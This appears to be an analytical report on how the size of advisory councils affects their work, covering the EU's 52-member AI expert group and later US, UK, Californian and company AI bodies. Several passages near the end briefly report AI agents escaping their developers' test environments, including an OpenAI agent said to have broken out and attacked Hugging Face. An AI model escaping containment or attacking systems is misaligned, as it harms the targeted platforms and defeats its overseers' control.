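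The method limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Berger and Nitsch fitted a U-shaped curve that is symmetrical around its lowest point. If that point is at five members, the curve gives a committee of nine the same inflation as a lone governor, even if few committees of nine actually did that badly. A smooth curve also cannot show a sudden break at 20 members or any other size.

Most committees rarely changed size, so the comparisons within countries rest on relatively few cases. Brazil's committee changed the most, shrinking from as many as 26 members to nine in the late 1980s, and Brazil also had some of the world's highest inflation. Berger and Nitsch adjusted the inflation figures to stop such extremes from dominating the result, but a reform that shrinks a committee may also change much else.

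*Central Bank Boards around the World* (Berger, Nitsch and Lybek, 2007) looked at 84 central banks and found larger boards in countries that were bigger, more diverse or more democratic. Boards were also larger at independent central banks with more staff. Some of these features may themselves affect inflation, so simply comparing inflation under large and small boards could make large boards look better or worse than they are.

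The best size may also depend on how large the economy is. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Size*, Erhart and Vasquez-Paz (2007) surveyed monetary policy committees in 85 countries, starting from the usual recommendation of five to nine members. But they judged the committees of the United States, Japan and the euro area to be close to the right size for their large economies, although the euro area's had about 19 members. They thought several smaller countries had too many members.

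Berger and Nitsch left out informal meetings before a decision because these are hard to document. Their data therefore cannot show whether large committees did worse because everyone talked or because a few members had already settled the matter. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, feared the second outcome when he defended his nine-member committee to Parliament in 2007. He thought a much larger committee would lead to deliberations among an inner group, because it would be "simply too big to have a sensible discussion". King had an obvious interest in defending his committee, but he also had years of experience with it.

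### What applies to a council that only advises

There is no good evidence that decision-making bodies stop working at about 20 members. There is better evidence that they gradually work less well as they grow, starting at much smaller sizes. The German boards are the strongest case because the law, not the company's circumstances, increased their size. The central bank studies point the same way but separate cause from effect less clearly. None of these studies establishes a single best size, and above 20 members they cover almost only cabinets, so the evidence there is very limited.

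None of the studies covers purely advisory bodies, and some of the findings should apply less to such bodies. A central bank can set only one interest rate, so its members must eventually agree on one. An advisory council can tell whoever it advises that 25 members want a licence for powerful AI models and 15 do not, and give both sets of reasons, so failing to agree matters less. Extra members can also add knowledge. Berger and Nitsch found lower inflation where central banks reserved seats for regional representatives, perhaps because these members brought information that the others lacked. An AI council might gain in the same way from adding a hospital engineer or a specialist in biological weapons, even if it already had 20 members.

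The loss of effort that Sibert describes should apply to advisory councils almost unchanged, and so should the remedy of making each member's contribution identifiable. Councils may also have a problem similar to the spending problem in cabinets. Each member gains from adding a favourite recommendation, but together the additions can make the report too long for anyone to act on, which hurts the whole council.

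The German law also resembles the balance rules that enlarge public councils. In both cases, someone other than the people who need the body to work sets minimum requirements for its membership. Such rules may be justified even if they make a council less efficient, since it also has to be legitimate, but the German results are a reason to expect some loss of efficiency even with fewer than 20 members.

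Parkinson distinguished committees whose members have something to gain from those whose members only have something to contribute, and his theory was about the first kind. An AI council can be either, depending on whether people join to share what they know or to protect an interest and enjoy the prestige. If most want the seat for its own sake, the pressure to add members will continue at any size. A principal that cuts such a council from 24 members to 19 will save some speaking time but has no reason to expect a sudden improvement from crossing Parkinson's threshold.

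## What happened inside the European Union's 52-member expert group on AI?

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members, more than twice the number at which Parkinson expected a committee to fail. It still finished its ethics guidelines in nine months, and every member signed them. Some members then complained publicly that the text had lost its most important parts. The group is better documented than most councils because its rules, agendas and drafts are public, and both its coordinator and its critics have written about it.

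### What the Commission asked for

The group first met on 27 June 2018. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its tasks were to propose ethics guidelines, recommend policies and steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone. The guidelines were to be voluntary for organisations that build or use AI. The policy recommendations were for governments and EU institutions, and could include proposals for new laws.

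The group had to deliver a first draft of the guidelines after six months and the final version three months later. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote in her own name that this deadline was very short for such a large group that also had a second report to write (*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Another Commission expert group, on digital technology and jobs, also had nine months but had only nine members.

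Slides by Metzinger (2019), a philosopher who represented European universities in the group, list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, include trade associations and count 26 members from industry, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, count 24 from business and put bodies such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in a separate category.

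Some companies were represented in more than one way. Ursula Pachl, a member from the consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

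### The rules and who controlled them

The *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* gave the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, a large role in the group. The department called the meetings, provided the secretariat and could replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row. The secretariat drew up the agenda under the chair's responsibility, though the members adopted it at the start of each meeting.

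The rules created two working groups, one for each report, and DG CONNECT appointed their chairs. The finished texts had to go back to all 52 members for comment and adoption. The group was to decide by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a simple majority of its members. That meant 27 votes, so the 26 industry members could have blocked a text by voting together, but could not have passed one alone.

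Members who lost a vote or abstained had the right to attach their reasons to the report. Smuha describes a broader right, under which any member could withhold a signature and write a dissenting opinion. Nobody used the right in either form. But the written rule covers dissent only after a vote, so when a group avoids voting, dissent becomes less natural too.

Deliberations were confidential unless a majority of members and DG CONNECT agreed to open them. The secretariat had to publish minutes, but the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) do not name the members who made each point in discussion. Outsiders therefore depend on members who chose to tell them who argued for what.

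Forty-four members attended that first meeting. A Commission official chaired it, explained what the Commission expected and announced that Ala-Pietilä would lead the group. A member of the responsible commissioner's staff told the members there was "no time to lose". The members then split into four groups that the organisers had chosen in advance.

### Who held the pen

By October 2018, 12 sub-groups were doing the work, each with two rapporteurs. Four sub-groups wrote the ethics guidelines and eight wrote the policy recommendations, according to slides from the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) in Helsinki. Loi and colleagues mention complaints about a "convoluted process" with 14 parallel working groups, a figure that may include the two official working groups as well as the 12 sub-groups.

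Three people were rapporteurs twice, so 21 members filled the 24 posts. Including the chair and the two working-group chairs, 24 of the 52 members had a named role in producing the texts. The work was spread much more widely than in Parkinson's picture, in which five people settle everything beforehand.

Who worked on which subject still mattered. Two academics drafted the section on core values, while the checklist that companies would use to assess their own AI went to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DIGITALEUROPE, and a member from the chemicals company Bayer. Each of the other two guideline sections had one rapporteur from a university and one from a company. Few members volunteered for the sub-groups on citizens and on the public sector, even though the organisers called the public sector a crucial subject.

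Rapporteurs had to send their sections to Smuha by 21 October, and a master version would then go round for comments. The chairs themselves were to combine members' ideas for an opening "vision". As the official assembling the document from a dozen pieces, Smuha had many chances to influence it, but no public evidence shows that she changed its substance.

Most of the early discussion took place in sub-groups. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) for 8 November set aside six hours for sub-groups, six meeting at a time, and an hour and three-quarters for the full group, including 45 minutes of Commission presentations. According to the slides for the same meeting, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), every member was asked to help write for two sub-groups. If everyone had done so, the sub-groups would have averaged just under nine people, few enough for a real exchange.

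These arrangements made it harder for members to follow the whole report. Someone who worked on red lines that morning could not attend the regulation sub-group, which met at the same time. In Helsinki the full membership had set aside 75 minutes to hear from ten sub-groups, or seven and a half minutes each. The plenary had more time for the text in February and March 2019, when it met to seek agreement chapter by chapter.

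### The red lines

The best-known dispute was about whether the guidelines should name uses of AI that Europe would never accept. Some members had already asked for limits at the first meeting, for example on military systems. "Red Lines" became one of the four planned sections, and its rapporteurs were Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the two men organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. The list made it into at least one full draft. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, describes a leaked version that listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory".

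The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, called these uses "critical concerns" instead. The group admitted that it had not agreed how worrying they were, asked the public for comments and warned that it might shorten the list. The new wording also left more room for exceptions. For example, the group accepted scoring citizens in limited areas, such as schools and driving licences, if the procedure was transparent.

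The final text of April 2019 omitted the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". The group still listed covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as examples of critical concerns, and Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* adds the scoring of people without their knowledge. Smuha also points to a general rule that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an AI system "should not proceed in that form". This is a kind of prohibition, but the developer judges when it applies. Metzinger had wanted the group to make that judgment in advance for a few uses.

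Metzinger blamed industry members for the change. Pachl specifically blamed Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, and the confidentiality rule makes their account hard to check. The group had dropped the label by 18 December, before the public consultation began, so public comments cannot explain the change. Industry against everyone else is also an imperfect description of the dispute, since one of the two people who drafted the list worked for a company.

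### The passage on long-term risks

The December draft also had a short section on possible long-term dangers. It listed conscious AI systems, systems that make their own moral judgments and act on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could repeatedly improve itself. (AGI is AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can.) The reasoning was that research into these developments was worth funding because they could do great harm, even if they were very unlikely. A footnote explained that an AGI might lose its alignment with human values while improving itself, even if its designers had been careful.

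The group called the draft's section on long-term risks "highly controversial" and asked the public about it. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, but Smuha reports that they were as divided on AGI as the members were. No other subject caused as much argument. Members accepted that long-term risks in general were worth assessing, but they debated until the last hour of the last meeting whether AGI and the section's other examples were real examples of such risks.

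Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Their article quotes neither of them, so the exact terms of the threat are uncertain. A footnote in the final version recorded that some members thought strong AI, artificial consciousness or superintelligence could be long-term risks, while many others thought this unrealistic.

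That footnote showed the Commission that its advisers disagreed, but it left out the argument about low probability and great harm, so the members who took the risk seriously signed a text without their reasons in it. A two-page minority opinion would have been more useful to a body deciding whether to fund research.

### Ethics washing, and the case for the result

Metzinger's broader complaint was about *ethics washing*, which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He applied the term both to companies that pay for ethics institutes and to governments that appoint commissions, and he wanted binding rules made through a democratic process. Klöver and Fanta offer some evidence of delay. The group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because members feared the guidelines would be late, which gave companies more time without new rules.

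Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so it makes little sense to blame the group for writing them. Members also took the criticism seriously enough to set up a small legal task force after the consultation to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace law. The final text treats obeying the law as a separate condition of "trustworthy AI". Three months later the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns and consider compulsory checks before high-impact systems go into use.

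It is hard to accuse the group as a whole of using ethics to delay legislation, because it recommended that the EU consider legislating. Some members may still have hoped that a long discussion of ethics would postpone legislation. The accusation is stronger against the Commission, which chose to begin with voluntary guidelines, although this does not prove that it wanted to avoid regulation.

Supporters also saw the group's breadth as an achievement. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a breakthrough because it came from such a diverse group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used the same idea of trustworthy AI in its principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. Smuha takes this as confirmation that the framework was sound, but some experts belonged to both the EU and OECD groups, so the OECD's endorsement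 was hardly independent.

Even Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. In excerpts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he also called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of. Both judgments can be true, because few governments had anything similar in 2019.

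### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The final guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019):

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The Commission endorsed all seven requirements in a formal policy statement on the day the guidelines came out. It has about 700 expert groups and rarely endorses their reports this way. Smuha thinks agreement came quickly because the members had already argued through many of the differences that divide the Commission's own departments. If so, the group's broad membership saved the Commission some work, a benefit that experiments on discussion would not detect.

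Relations were worse by 2020. On 19 February, the Commission published a White Paper on its plans for AI policy. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, responded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the Commission had prepared the paper without direct input from the group, had not waited for its final results, and had left members to learn about it from the press. They said the paper ignored most of the group's detailed proposals, including one for 720 university chairs in AI ethics, and they called the group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf".

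In their own article, group members also welcomed the White Paper's commitment to trustworthiness. They thought its best idea was to assess high-risk AI before companies could sell it in Europe, and the group had proposed something similar in June 2019. Its members had reason to feel slighted, but the Commission had been in possession of their policy recommendations for eight months, and at least part of its plan matched them.

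The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains more of the group's ideas. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats the seven requirements as voluntary principles. For high-risk systems, the Act turns several of them into legal duties, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. It also bans certain practices, as Metzinger and Bergmann had tried to do in the guidelines.

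| Red line proposed in 2018 | Published draft, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification, as by face recognition | A strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Bans real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases |
| Citizen scoring | A danger to freedom, especially when disproportionate | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
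| Covert AI | Developers should make sure people know or can find out | Usually requires disclosure; no general ban |
| Autonomous weapons | A fundamental ethical concern | Does not apply to military systems |

The Act also bans practices outside these four, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The match is only partial, so it does not prove that the group caused the bans. The European Parliament and campaigners had also pressed for restrictions, and the law came five years after the guidelines, following about three years of negotiation over the Commission's proposal. The reference to the seven requirements is better evidence of influence because it names its source.

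The long-term risks also returned during negotiations over the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Legislators added such rules, and the final preamble mentions models that may escape human control or copy themselves. The group deserves little credit for this, since it had reduced its warning about long-term risks to a footnote.

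### Which explanation fits best

If Metzinger and Pachl's account is right, the industry-heavy membership could plausibly explain the loss of the red lines. It does not explain the long-term passage, because the two members who reportedly threatened to leave were academics. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, members' opinions often did not depend on whether they came from industry, academia or civil society.

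Haste also hurt the group's checklist. The group had wanted to test it on real uses of AI before releasing it, and in December it promised tailored versions for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, insurance and policing. It ran out of time and persuaded the Commission to run a trial afterward, which delayed the finished checklist until July 2020. A longer timetable would have produced a better checklist sooner, but it probably would not have settled the argument about AGI, because members disagreed about what was possible.

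The search for consensus explains both disputes better. When everyone must be able to sign, a member can get a sentence removed by refusing to accept it, and anyone who wants to keep it has to persuade all the objectors, so often only vague wording is left. A threat to resign is powerful under these conditions, since a group that loses two prominent ethicists can hardly present its ethics guidelines as agreed.

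Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular sentence unacceptable. The chance that at least one person objects is about 37% in a group of nine and about 93% in a group of 52. These figures are not predictions, since real members influence one another and often give way, but they show why a large group that insists on unanimity will find it hard to say anything bold.

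The group did not have to insist on consensus. Its rules allowed a vote, and the final text carried a notice that not every member agreed with every statement. Industry held 26 seats, so a vote might still have removed the red lines, but the outvoted members would then have had a clear right to publish their reasons alongside the guidelines. Publishing them would have ended the group's appearance of unity and given the Commission a more accurate account of what its advisers thought.

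The Commission's control mattered most before drafting began, when it chose the members, the deadline and the voluntary form of the guidelines, and after drafting ended, when it decided what to use. There is no public evidence that its officials asked for either passage to be removed. Its influence over the final wording may have been mostly indirect, through its choice of members and the short deadline.

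### Whether a small group took over

Delegation is the only one of the four forms of displacement that the documents clearly show. The rules assigned each report to a working group, and the slides name the rapporteurs who drafted its parts. But the plenary, or a large part of it, kept real influence over the text on at least two subjects. Other members overturned the first version of the red lines, which Metzinger and Bergmann had written, and the full group argued about AGI to the end.

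The evidence that the Commission bypassed the group is weaker and concerns the White Paper. Two members say the Commission wrote it without consulting them, and it appeared five months before the group's final checklist. But the Commission already had the group's main recommendations and did not adopt many of them, so it may simply have rejected the advice without telling the group why.

Rapporteurs met separately, but nobody has shown that a pre-meeting settled either dispute. In the November slides, those working on the guidelines were asked to stay behind to coordinate, and the agenda allowed an extra hour for this. They could have used these meetings to settle contested points or only to avoid duplicating text, and no public minutes record what was said.

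It is also unproven that another body replaced the group. The Commission had set it up as a temporary body, so it was expected to end after its last report. The AI Act later provided for a scientific panel of independent experts, but that panel's main job is to help enforce the Act, which did not exist when the Commission appointed the 52 members.

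## Have governments and companies turned from large AI councils to small groups?

In the autumn of 2026, a few officials were coordinating AI policy in Washington, and California's governor had just picked four experts to advise him. This does not mean small groups had replaced large councils. A council may close because voters elected a new president, and a company that relies on a small committee may never have had a large council.

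| Body | Members | Task | Meetings and output | Who made the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 27 at first | Advise the President | Public meetings from May 2022; first report in 2023 | White House and agencies |
| US AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22 | Advise the homeland security secretary | First met in May 2024; one framework that November | The secretary |
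| US President's science council, 2025 | 13, plus two co-chairs, in March 2026 | Advise the President | First meeting announced in November 2026 | White House |
| US Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Four leaders; at least nine officials in all | Coordinate policy and report on AI's risks | At least three meetings by 3 December 2026 | The President, agencies and companies |
| UK AI Council, 2019 | About 20 | Advise ministers | A "roadmap" in 2021 | Ministers |
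| California's AI experts, 2026 | 4 | Advise on the governor's AI order | Named in September 2026 | Governor and legislature |
| Google's external council, 2019 | 8 | Advise on Google's use of AI | Never met | Google's executives |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 | 4 | Oversee the safety of models | Meets in private | The committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | 5 at first | Elect some of the company's directors | Meets in private | The board and executives |

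### American councils before 2025

Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 law, and the Commerce Department appointed its first members in 2022. The committee produced a report in 2023, but the White House made the main decisions about AI that year. In July it negotiated voluntary safety commitments with seven leading companies, and in October President Biden signed an executive order that gave new tasks to most of the government.

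To coordinate that work, the order set up a White House AI Council made up entirely of senior officials. The council was useful because each member ran, or could speak for, a department that had to carry out part of the order. The administration can't have preferred it to a panel of outsiders for being small, because it had more than twenty members.

The same order led to the AI Safety and Security Board, which advised the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November 2024 the board published a framework that set out what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do.

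Two months later, within about a day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI board. The order applied to committees of every size, and a smaller board that was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies also lost its members. The AI board would almost certainly have lost its members even if it had only had five.

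A president can't abolish the National AI Advisory Committee on his own, because a statute created it, but he can ignore it or leave its seats empty. Its status since January 2025 is unclear, so it is a poor test of any explanation.

### A science council that waited 21 months

President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in his first week back in office. In *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the White House promised to bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government". In February 2026, more than a year later, the White House still had not announced any members, and Foushee (2026) led a letter from members of Congress asking it for transparency about the council.

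Trump named the first 13 members of his science and technology council in March. Reuters' *Trump names Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang to science and tech council* reported that the council was expected to play "a key role" in the American response to global competition in AI. Nearly all the members were current or former chief executives, and only one was a university scientist. Taylor points out that earlier presidents had mixed academics with people from industry, who were usually research heads or chief technology officers.

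The council then waited again. The American Institute of Physics listed PCAST's first meeting among coming events only on 2 November 2026, in *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026).

The administration did not wait for it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the President presented a plan for national AI legislation in March 2026, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks. In June he signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), that order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced ("frontier") models before their release. On 29 September he and six companies signed a one-page accord on safety audits.

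None of these decisions can have drawn on the council's collective advice, because it had not met. This is good evidence that the council was bypassed, but it doesn't show that individual members lacked influence. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, Jensen Huang runs Nvidia and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and all three companies signed the accord. One of the council's co-chairs, the investor David Sacks, was still the President's "AI czar", an informal title for the person in charge of AI policy, when the White House named the first members in March. People like these can reach the President without waiting for the council to meet.

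Size is a poor explanation for the delay, because President Biden's larger council did much more. It held its first meeting, which was public, eight months after he took office, according to the White House's *Readout of the First PCAST Meeting* (2021). It also wrote a report that his executive order on AI had called for, on how AI could help research. Members approved the report unanimously in April 2024 after nearly an hour of public discussion, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list 28 members, so an equal share of that hour would have been about two minutes each.

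Two minutes is not enough to deliberate, and most of the thinking had probably happened earlier. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* explains that subcommittees do most of PCAST's work and that staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports. Although the council delegated this work, it still answered a question the President had asked it. But the report was about AI in laboratories, a fairly safe subject, so it is weak evidence of whether Biden would have let 28 advisers shape his policy on dangerous models.

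Trump's first science council had only 13 members besides its chair, yet it did not meet until November 2019, almost three years into his first term. His second council, also small, was slow to start too, while Biden's large one was not. The president seems to matter more than the number of seats, though there are only three councils to compare.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence.") The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also became the new AI czar. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director.

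The whole group has more than four members. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists others, including the vice president, the defence secretary, the treasury secretary and chief of staff Susie Wiles. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. That makes at least nine officials and two outsiders, compared with 15 people on the science council in March. The difference is too small to explain why one group received the President's attention and the other did not.

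The Force has little formal power. It has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and it answers to the President and Wiles. Its charter requires it to report to them within 120 days and recommend how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better to AI incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force may examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

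But its members can act through their own offices. According to Stan, for example, Ferguson's agency has opened an inquiry into AI agents that escaped their developers' test environments. The inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit research group. If Ferguson and Michael agree in a meeting, each can then instruct their own staff. Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta, but his seat on PCAST gives him no authority over any part of the government.

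The Force soon went beyond preparing a report. On 12 November its members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December they met the six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, but negotiating deadlines with companies is closer to governing than to advising.

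At the October meeting, the Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the science council (PCAST), as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses that could be turned to harm, and "model control and accountability". The council was therefore consulted only after the main decisions of 2025 and 2026, and on questions that a smaller group chose before the council had met.

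The council has only about three months from its first meeting, because the 120 days began when the charter was adopted on 15 October and end on 12 February 2027. Model control is one of the three subjects on which the Force wants the council's advice, yet the companies agreed dates for controls on their models only a month after AIP announced that meeting. The council's report could still change what those controls contain. If the Force publishes its own conclusions without waiting for the report, or never mentions it, the consultation will have been mostly for show.

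The White House has also sought more control over the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a tiny group of experts in the Commerce Department that tests AI models on a budget of $10 million a year. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that politics will affect its findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more money. Because the centre was already so small, the wish for a smaller group cannot have been the White House's reason.

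### Britain and California

Britain is the closest match to the claim. The UK AI Council, set up in 2019, had about 20 members from business, universities and public bodies. The council called for a national AI strategy in its January 2021 roadmap, and the government published one that September, though ministers may have wanted one anyway. In 2023 the government closed the council and also set up a taskforce on advanced AI models, with £100 million and a single chair, the investor Ian Hogarth.

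A taskforce led by one person therefore replaced a large council. But the taskforce soon became what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and employs far more people than the council had members. The government mainly replaced part-time advisers with full-time staff. Even a council of eight could not have tested a new model every few weeks, so the council might have closed even if it had been small.

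British ministers also rely on individuals. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. She then moved to two lighter roles, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her roles link the institute to the Taskforce, but this does not establish that the institute formally advises it. The Cabinet Office did not say in its announcement how large the Taskforce is or what it may decide, so the Taskforce cannot yet count as a small group that took over from a large one.

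In California, Governor Gavin Newsom named four experts on 23 September 2026 to advise on recommendations required by his executive order on AI. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies them as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The proposals before them include placing independent inspectors inside AI companies to check their safety claims and requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. A state agency convenes the experts, but the governor and the legislature keep the power to act on their recommendations.

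Newsom's four advisers followed a group of three, not a larger council. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, he had turned to three well-known experts, who then led a report on frontier AI. His approach shows that a government in a hurry may choose a few advisers from the start, without first losing patience with many.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

A small council can also fail. In March 2019 Google appointed eight people to an external council on the ethics of AI, and it dissolved the council eight days later. The BCG Henderson Institute, a research arm of the Boston Consulting Group, blames the council's design. Google planned only four meetings a year and expected members to work unpaid. It had not made clear which projects they would monitor, to whom they would report or which executives would act on their recommendations.

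Those faults might eventually have ruined the council, but a protest by Google's employees ended it first. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. With eight members, the council was small enough for free discussion, but it never met, so it can't have failed because its members deliberated badly.

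The philosopher Luciano Floridi belonged to both Google's council and the EU's 52-member expert group. Google closed its council on 4 April 2019, and the European Commission published the EU group's ethics guidelines four days later. The EU group had a secretariat, a deadline and a promise from the body it advised to receive its report. Google's council did not clearly have any of these.

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on small bodies that have formal power. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. By that September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, chaired a committee of four. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, so it is formally a decision-making body. Its independence depends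 on who appoints its members and what information the company gives them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began in 2023 with five trustees who had no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic planned for them to eventually elect a majority. The trustees do not decide whether to release a model, but the directors they elect can dismiss the chief executive, who does. Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

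Neither body replaced a large council. Anthropic added advisers in 2025, when it started a national security council with 11 members. The White House accord may lead to more small committees, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the other four signatories will aim to have independent committees of their boards review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

A small group can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to make it last. In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back in the job and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

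### Size and its rivals

Nine of these cases have a clear enough history to compare. They are the end of the homeland security board, the closure of the UK AI Council, the science council's long wait, the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's move toward the testing centre, California's four experts, Google's council, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust. Some support more than one explanation.

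| Explanation | Cases that support it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The body was too large | 1: UK AI Council | Weak. A smaller leadership followed, but nothing shows that size was the reason |
| Change of government | 2: homeland security board, science council | Strong for the board, partial for the council |
| Urgency | 3: Super Intelligence Force, UK AI Council, California | Moderate. All three followed fast changes in AI |
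| Secrecy | 2: Super Intelligence Force, OpenAI's committee | Weak. The motive is plausible but unproven |
| Distrust of outsiders | 2: Google's council, science council | Strong for Google, weak for the science council |
| Executives always held the authority | 7: all but OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust | Strong, but it cannot explain why anything changed |

Of the possible explanations for a change, urgency has the most support. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within months, the Force had a 120-day deadline and Newsom's experts had their task. In Britain, the taskforce of 2023 followed the sudden success of ChatGPT. But urgency and size are hard to separate, because a large council takes longer to convene, and a minister who says there is no time to consult forty people is partly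 objecting to the number. The science council is evidence against this reading, since the White House could have convened 15 people at any point after March 2026 but waited more than seven months to do so.

Secrecy is another good reason to keep a group small and official. OpenAI's committee has to discuss unreleased models, and an intelligence director leads the Force. A body made up entirely of federal officials is also exempt from the open-meeting rules that apply to PCAST, although the Force's two outside participants make it less clear whether the Force is exempt. There is no direct evidence that anyone acted on these considerations.

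At Google, employees, not executives, distrusted an outsider. With the science council, the distrust was mainly of academics. When the White House re-established the council, it warned that "ideological agendas" threatened science and chose almost nobody from a university. This distrust can explain who received a seat, but not why chief executives whom the President had chosen himself waited so long for a meeting.

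The last explanation fits the most cases but is the least informative. Presidents, ministers and chief executives had the final say before, during and after the councils, so their authority can't explain why influence moved in 2023 or 2026.

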